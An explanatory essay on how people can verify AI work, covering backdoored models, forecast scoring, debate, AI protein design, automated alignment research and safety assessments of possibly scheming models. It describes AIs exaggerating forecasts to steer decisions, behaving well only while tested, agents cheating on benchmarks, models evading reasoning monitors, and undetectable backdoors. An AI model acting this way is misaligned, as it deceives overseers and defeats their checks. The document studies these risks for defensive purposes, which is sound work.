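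Formal proof can exclude a whole class of flaws. Dafny, for example, won't accept a program unless it can prove that the program never reads or writes outside a list. This check would rule out the crash in the sorting function. But a proof wouldn't reveal kinds of flaws that the specification doesn't mention, such as a running time that gives away a password.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

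Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a verifier may be unable to find a hidden flaw in a trained model even with unlimited access to it. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The company builds in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval. The company could then charge applicants for making that change.

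The bank can measure the model's average accuracy on past applications, but the backdoor won't affect the result. In one version of the construction, the model checks for a digital signature hidden in the application. Only someone with the company's secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank would have to break the signature scheme to find an application that triggers the backdoor. A sorting function could hide a fault in the same way, but anyone reading its code would at least see the signature check.

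Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some simple types of model, a company can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the model's complete description and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The result doesn't cover the methods developers use to train today's large language models, so it isn't evidence that any of those models has a backdoor. But it shows that a verifier can't treat a thorough search that finds nothing as proof that a model is safe.

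The bank may be able to stop the backdoor from working even if it can't find it. It could supply the random numbers and require the company to prove that it followed the training procedure, although this takes a lot of computation and works only if the bank knows which procedure to ask for. It could also add random noise to each application, which can disrupt the backdoor if the bank knows how small the company's secret changes are. Some further training by the bank might not help, because signature-based backdoors can survive it.

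Someone who needs a sorting function can refuse a trained model and ask for an ordinary program with a proof that it sorts correctly. A bank can't do the same for loan decisions, because it has no specification of a good loan. It could still limit the damage by letting the model recommend loans only up to a certain size and having a person approve the rest.

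## Forecasts and policy advice

There is no specification of a good policy, or of a good loan, that a program could apply. But the AI's twenty pages on charging drivers contain several kinds of claim, and the council can check some of them separately.

### Taking a recommendation apart

Suppose the AI recommends a charge of £5 a day, and its argument comes down to five claims.

| Part | Claim | Check | Cost | What remains unchecked |
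|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | 60,000 cars enter the centre each working day | Look up the traffic counts | Minutes | Whether the AI left out other relevant facts |
| Calculation | 45,000 paying cars on 250 days bring in £56.25 million a year | Redo the arithmetic | Seconds | Whether the inputs are right |
| Forecast | Traffic will fall by 25% in the first year | Wait and count the cars | A year | Later years |
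| Causal claim | The charge will cause this fall | Run a pilot or a randomised trial | Months, and a lot of money | Whether the result would last |
| Value judgment | Faster buses matter more than the burden on low-paid drivers | None; the councillors have to decide | Public debate | Whether they decide well |

The revenue calculation depends on the traffic forecast. It uses 45,000 cars because the AI expects traffic to fall by 25%. If traffic falls by 40% instead, the charge will bring in only £45 million, even though the arithmetic is correct. The forecast can also be right when the causal claim is wrong. If petrol becomes much more expensive that year, traffic might fall by 25% without any charge.

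The council can ask for a break-even point, which stops the AI from hiding a value judgment in its conclusion. Suppose the charge would cost low-paid drivers £6 million a year and save bus passengers a million hours, and nothing else mattered. The charge would then be worthwhile only if an hour saved on the bus was worth more than £6 taken from a low-paid driver. The AI can calculate the £6, and the councillors can decide whether the hour is worth more.

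### Scoring forecasts by their outcomes

A verifier can't tell much about whether a probability was right from one outcome. If the AI gives a 70% chance that traffic will fall by at least a fifth, and it doesn't, 70% may still have been the right figure. The verifier needs to wait for the outcomes of many forecasts and apply a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

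The most common proper rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(r-y)^2,$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who believes that the probability is 70% expects a score of

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = 0.21 + (r-0.7)^2,$$

which is lowest at r = 0.7.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
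|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the score were the distance between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes the event is 70% likely would then expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

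Even a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice only if the forecaster cares about nothing but its score. An AI that wanted the council to adopt the charge could report 80% when its actual estimate was 70%, and worsen its expected score by only 0.01.

### How many questions it takes

Small differences in skill are hard to detect. Suppose the true probability is 70% on every question. One forecaster always reports 70%, while another is off by five points and reports 65% or 75% at random. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.2125. The average difference, Δ = 0.0025, is small compared with σ = 0.046, the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the verifier needs about

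$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 2600$$

resolved questions. If the second forecaster is off by ten points, about 660 are enough. After only 50 questions, the forecaster who is off by five points will be ahead about 35% of the time. These figures assume independent questions. Fifty questions that all depend on the same election provide much less information than fifty unrelated ones.

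### AI and human forecasters in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
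| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. The bots would score about −20 for giving that outcome 49% when the professionals gave it 60%, and about −0.26 for giving it 60% when the professionals gave it 60.2%. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

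Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported on 20 August that a bot was leading the summer contest and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. When it ended in September, AI systems were first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But each cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck strongly affects the rankings.

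A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

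Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. The council's question has no market price to copy, so an AI may do worse on it than its ForecastBench score suggests.

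### Why a good record doesn't verify advice

Even if the AI had won every contest of 2026, the council would see the result of only the option it chose. If it rejects the charge, it will never find out what the charge would have done. An AI that wanted the council to reject the charge could therefore predict that the charge would empty the shops. If the council believed this and rejected the charge, no outcome could show that the prediction was wrong. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they can't score a forecast about an option the council didn't choose.

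Some effects also come too late to help check the advice. A charge might change where people live and where companies open offices, but this could take decades. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, points out that the questions in Metaculus's comparisons are all short-term. An AI could answer honestly about next month and dishonestly about 2045, because the date shows which answers people will soon check. Similarly, a program that can tell when the linearity test is over could behave well during the test and cheat afterwards.

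An honest AI can have this problem too, because accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI progress may be another weak area. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) recalls that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. One surprise at 5% would be weak evidence of bias, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem.

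Advice can also change the outcome. If the AI predicts that shops in the centre will lose customers, their owners may move out and make the prediction come true. A useful warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If the AI predicts that buses will be overcrowded and the city buys more buses, the forecast will look wrong because the city acted on it.

### Consistency checks

A verifier can test whether an AI's forecasts are consistent with each other before any outcome is known. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance that traffic will fall by at least a fifth and a 60% chance that it won't. If it bet at these odds, someone could sell it one bet on each outcome, charging 60p per bet and paying £1 on the winning one. The seller would collect £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever happened.

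Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit and applied ten different checks. One of them concerns conditional probabilities:

$$P(A)\cdot P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

If the AI gives a 50% chance that the council adopts the charge and an 80% chance that traffic falls if it does, it must give a 40% chance that both happen.

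Forecasters that did badly on this check also tended to have worse Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The check on opposite outcomes was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered only a few forecasters, all based on 2024 models. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

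Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several checks, and an AI with coherent but false beliefs about the city could pass them all. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks, their accuracy didn't reliably improve. The council can therefore question the AI's forecasts when they are inconsistent, but should not treat consistency as evidence that they are true.

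### Conditional forecasts

The council can ask for two conditional forecasts, one of what will happen if it adopts the charge and one of what will happen if it doesn't. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

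Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead the council about causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a recession. In a recession the council would need money and would adopt the charge with probability 80%, and otherwise with probability 20%. Shop sales fall with probability 60% in a recession and 20% otherwise, and the charge has no effect on them. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

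- If the council adopts the charge, sales will fall with probability 52%.
- If it doesn't, sales will fall with probability 28%.

The charge looks harmful only because the council is more likely to adopt it in a recession. If the AI gives separate forecasts for a recession and for no recession, the probability is the same with or without the charge, at 60% in a recession and 20% otherwise.

Alexander suggests that an AI could do this for many variables at once, which would take people far too long. The AI would have to include every variable that matters. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to measure how well AI systems make causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't do that with the real city,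 so good results in the game would be indirect evidence.

### AI help with disputed claims

Some of the AI's claims about other cities will be disputed, and the councillors may already have strong opinions about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps people in this position. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The correct answers came from expert checks against scientific papers. Each person gave an initial verdict, questioned either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and then gave a final verdict. The adviser argued for a side chosen at random.

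| AI help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The average for the single adviser hides two large effects. In the study, people were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer, but in only 37% when it argued for the wrong one. A persuasive model can therefore mislead people who would have been right without it. Among those who started with the right answer and met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3% kept their answer.

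People's confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after a debate, compared with 0.335 after hearing a single adviser (lower is better). Giving every claim a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing a single adviser.

Debate reduced the harm, but 30% of final verdicts were still wrong. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only about 5 points for sceptics, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance. The debaters used GPT-4o, an older model, and had access to relevant scientific sources, whereas the council has no source that shows what effect its own charge will have in five years.

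### Judging before the outcome is known

The council has to vote on a transport policy before the buses change, so it is judging a prediction, and an AI can make a prediction persuasive without making it true. People may be better at judging outcomes than at producing them. Passengers who couldn't design the policy can still tell whether their bus has become faster, but only after the vote. If developers reward an AI for the councillors' approval on the day of the vote, the reward doesn't depend on whether the buses later get faster.

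A pilot lets people judge part of the outcome before making a final decision. Stockholm charged drivers for about seven months in 2006, and traffic entering and leaving the charging zone fell by roughly a fifth. When the trial ended, most of the traffic returned, which is good evidence that the charge caused most of the fall. The city held a referendum after the trial, and the charge became permanent in 2007. A pilot is expensive, because a city has to buy cameras and a payment system before it knows whether it will keep them. Seven months is also too short to show whether companies will move away.

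A randomised trial can separate cause from coincidence more reliably. The council could recruit 2,000 commuters, give each a travel budget and charge a randomly chosen half £5 from it whenever they drive into the centre. Petrol prices and the weather would affect both groups equally, so a large difference in how often they drove in would almost certainly be due to the charge. But with only 1,000 drivers paying, the roads would stay about as full as before. If everyone had to pay, the emptier roads might attract people who now take the train, and the trial can't show how many.

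## Research, including alignment research

A research paper usually makes several kinds of claims, which need different checks. Suppose an AI designs a small protein to block a receptor involved in a disease. It reports that the protein binds to the receptor, explains which parts of the two molecules hold them together, proposes what to test next, and concludes that the protein would make a safe drug.

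When an AI reports that a protein binds to its target, a verifier can check the result by repeating the measurement. A laboratory can also test the AI's explanation of why it binds by altering the parts that the AI says are responsible. If the explanation is right, altering those parts should stop the binding, and altering other parts should not. This test can refute an explanation, but it can't rule out a rival explanation that makes the same predictions.

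The suggestion about what to test next is a proposal that a laboratory can carry out, but the laboratory must first decide whether it is worth the money. The conclusion about safety is an overall assessment that combines many results into one judgment. A verifier can check each result and look for missing evidence, but no instrument measures how strongly the results together support the conclusion.

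### Proteins tested in the laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory tests of this kind. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target.

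A success rate of 11% is useful because laboratory tests screen out the failures. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing 40 designs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that binds. As with model judges, errors in the test matter more when few candidates are good. If 1% of the designs that don't bind tested positive, about 3 of the 35 apparent successes would be false positives.

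In a second round, GPT-6 redesigned parts of proteins that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 70% bound to their targets, as did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. These rates are higher partly because the model started from working proteins. OpenAI also reported that its latest internal model beat RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computational benchmark. This is weaker evidence than a laboratory test because a program scores the designs.

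A protein that binds its target may still be unsafe or have no therapeutic effect, and the model's explanation of why it binds may still be wrong. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote code to find shapes that would support that fit. Even if a resulting design binds, it may do so in some other way.

### Automated alignment researchers

Some alignment failures can be measured too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that tried to reduce ten such failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to repeatedly propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes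 on one processor and submit it for scoring.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which penalises neglecting any one of them. For example, closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another gives a mean of only 10%.

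The agents never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also held back one benchmark that they didn't mention to the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the best score beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose one of the leading methods for further tests, so an audit that played no part in the choice provides cleaner evidence about the chosen methods. In the audit, another model invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the failure over one to five turns of conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every case, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

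The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. This isn't a fair comparison of human and AI researchers, though, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

A sound measurement can still suggest a wrong explanation. Over each run, the agents' methods became more complex and scored higher, which suggested that complexity helped. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation between complexity and score was weaker or reversed.

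The scores also leave out most side effects. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but with their sample sizes a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following got worse under all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also couldn't measure failures that have no benchmark or that appear only when an AI works for days.

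AI monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. The monitors may have missed other cases of cheating.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to an audit score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This score is weaker evidence than the audits of the small models because Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit itself.

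### Experts' opinions and experimental results

A laboratory has to choose among research proposals before it has any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices as experienced researchers do. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model then had to pick the proposal a researcher had preferred.

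Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

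Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score 60% or better about 3% of the time, so with 19 models compared, one could plausibly have done so by luck. The other 18 all scored within the range expected from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the problem may be easy to fix. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written to answer, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

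In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found much better judgment on a different task. They gave models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test designed the experiments, and the same separate AI wrote and ran the code in every run. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt, with a wide plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times the efficiency, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40.

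Three differences between the benchmarks help explain these results. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so a model is marked wrong if it disagrees with a researcher, even if the proposal it preferred would have worked better. TasteVal scores models on the results of their experiments. Models in TASTE must also judge which problems are worth studying, while those in TasteVal are given the problem. Perhaps most importantly, a model in TasteVal sees a score after each experiment and can abandon a bad idea, but in TASTE it gets no feedback.

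Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by withholding the scores and the scoring method on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the expert, who still had the scores. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. Even with scores, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied, while the strongest human experts measured this variation at the start and ignored improvements smaller than that.

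### Testing every proposal

A laboratory normally learns the results of only the experiments it chooses to run. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) instead had an AI attempt every experiment that six models proposed, including those they ranked last. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Each model did this once alone and once as a team.

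The models' predictions had an average Brier score of 0.192 over 415 experiments, better than the 0.240 from always predicting the typical success rate. Their rankings were less useful. The experiment a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first was the most valuable about as often. Models also judged the value of the experiments, so the study has no human judgments to compare with.

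One case shows why a verifier shouldn't rely on whether an experiment passed its own test. Four AI researchers tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and their experiments passed, while the fourth had required 8 points and its experiment failed. All three AI reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis.

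*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals based on papers published up to 2025 with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely arrived at the same methods.

An idea that nobody published may still be good, so eleven people also reviewed 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 20 points lower than the papers on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. A laboratory that judged them by how well they were written would miss most of the difference. But the reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from an AI, which may have influenced their scores. Also, none of the six models was among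 the strongest of 2026.

When experiments are cheap, a laboratory can test many proposals instead of judging them. In Kanke's study, a model working alone cost about $15 per paper, including the five experiments. If testing a proposal takes a year and a thousand processors, the laboratory can't test many and has to rely more on people's judgment.

### Whether alignment research is easy to check

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. A reviewer can assess in hours a paper that took months to write. If he is right, people can hand much of the research to AI and still decide for themselves what to accept.

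The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is hopeful about research where experiments or formal methods provide feedback. If an AI says that its training method reduces deception on a benchmark, someone can run the method and check. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as an argument that some kind of training will make a much more capable model want to mislead its developers. Readers may only be able to test such an argument against other arguments.

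John Wentworth expects AIs to produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong, with flaws as easy to overlook as those of his refrigerator. He also used the example of halting programs to argue against the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

The evidence so far fits Carlsmith's distinction best. The automated researchers' methods kept working in tests they had not optimised for, which supports Leike's view of measurable research. But experienced researchers barely agreed about which proposals were better until they had discussed them and set aside the doubtful cases. Finished papers should be easier to judge than proposals because they contain results, so the disagreement doesn't refute Leike. But it does show that checking research can take less time than doing it and still be unreliable.

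### How a safety assessment could go wrong without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AIs doing research could lead people to release a dangerous model even if none of the AIs tries to. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI helps to study the next. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the developers release the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

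Researchers can't safely give a model the power to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. They have to measure something else, such as its answers in honesty tests or signals inside the network, and judge from that how it would behave when the stakes are real.

That judgment is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, though few could state exactly what makes it a bus. Judging what a body of evidence implies is harder. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it.

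If people misjudge some research in a consistent way, an AI that learns from their approval will learn the same mistakes. Further training to win approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Human researchers also feel pressure to impress reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be stronger for AIs.

AI errors may be harder to find for other reasons too. AIs may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent studying a model might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. AIs can also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

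In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. But a mistaken assessment of a model may be exposed only when the model is released, and by then the harm may be irreversible. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AIs must do these fuzzy tasks reliably before anyone depends on the assessment.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten lose their value as evidence.

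Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose scheming is as likely as not before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming model would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The odds are then

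$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 4^{-10}} \approx 10,$$

which leaves a 9% chance of scheming. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this. A single equally strong paper that doesn't depend on the theory would raise the odds to about 40 to 1 and cut the chance of scheming to 2.4%.

An assessor who knows about the shared theory can take it into account, but some connections are hard to see. The same AI may have written all ten papers, and the same people may have reviewed them all and missed the same kinds of mistakes. Comparing the papers two at a time can also miss connections, because three results can depend on each other even if every pair is independent. For instance, if you toss two fair coins, seeing one gives you no information about whether they match, but seeing both lets you know for certain.

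### Proposed remedies and replies

One response is to give AI researchers only work that a benchmark can score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks could score them, so fallible human approval wouldn't decide whether a method worked. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. This approach can produce better training methods, but someone still has to decide what a better score implies about a released model.

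Another reply is that training on a growing number of checkable tasks will also improve a model's judgment on tasks that are harder to check. For example, models already write well, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can reliably recognise good writing and therefore reward it, but can't do the same for hard-to-supervise tasks. A developer might instead train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. To confirm that this had worked, the developer would still face the original problem of recognising a better honesty test.

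Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research has the same weaknesses, and claim only that AI research is likely to have them to a greater degree. They support this with arguments rather than a measurement. To get evidence, they suggest that one team have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of planted error get past reviewers.

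Debate and similar methods aim to break a hard judgment into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts may still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The existing methods also lack a good way to recombine answers whose errors are related. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other in diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, which help with the connections that people know about.

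Another proposal is to replace a large collection of papers with a few new ones containing the most important information. A second AI would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would measure how much information the new papers preserved. People would then have less to check. But if all the original papers relied on the same mistaken theory, an accurate summary would rely on it too.

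To test remedies like these, researchers need questions that are hard to judge but have known answers. They could use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and measure how much a method helps the non-experts. They could also use research completed after a model's training data ends, since the model can't have read the results.

### "This model will not deceive us after deployment"

To check an AI's assessment of whether a model is deceptive, developers first have to define deception. Chen and colleagues studied one kind, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. Developers can test for this by asking a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asking again in a situation where a lie would be useful.

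| Part of the claim | Can developers measure it before release? |
|---|---|
| The model rarely lies in a given set of tests | Yes, by comparing its neutral answers with its answers under pressure |
| It rarely lies in new tests of a similar kind | Yes, with held-out tests and audits |
| It behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested | Partly, but it may recognise tests without showing it |
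| It has no plan to deceive people later | Only indirectly, from its reasoning or from signals inside the network |
| It will stay honest in situations that arise only after release | No |

The first two parts can also improve measurably. Chen and colleagues' best method against deception made a small model more honest on the held-out benchmark and in the audits, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

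Many tests can give an upper limit on how often a model lies. If the model doesn't lie in 3,000 test conversations, the developers can be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than 0.1% of similar ones. If it has a million such conversations a day, up to a thousand could still contain a lie.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose the developers think there is a 5% chance that the model lies only when it is sure nobody is testing it. Such a model would pass all 3,000 tests, as an honest one would, so passing them doesn't lower the 5% estimate. Three million more tests that the model could recognise wouldn't lower it either. Tests copied from real conversations are harder to recognise, but the developers can't safely copy a situation in which a successful lie would give the model control of something dangerous.

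Researchers can also look for evidence of dishonesty in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning when told to, although they were less likely overall than an earlier model to break safety restrictions. Signals inside the network might reveal a lie that the written reasoning hides. However, researchers need examples of the model lying to learn what those signals look like, and the examples usually come from tests. If the model's lies in real use look different inside the network, the honesty tests and the search for internal signals may both fail for the same reason, so the assessment shouldn't count them as independent.

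After release, the developers can check some of the model's statements against the facts and correct their estimate. They will learn least about successful lies, because undetected lies look like honest answers in the records.

The developers could make a narrower claim that the evidence supports, such as that in 3,000 conversations based on recent real use, the model never contradicted under pressure what it had said when asked neutrally. If a customer needs stronger protection, the developers can limit the model to work whose results somebody can check without trusting the model, and require a person to approve any action that is hard to undo.
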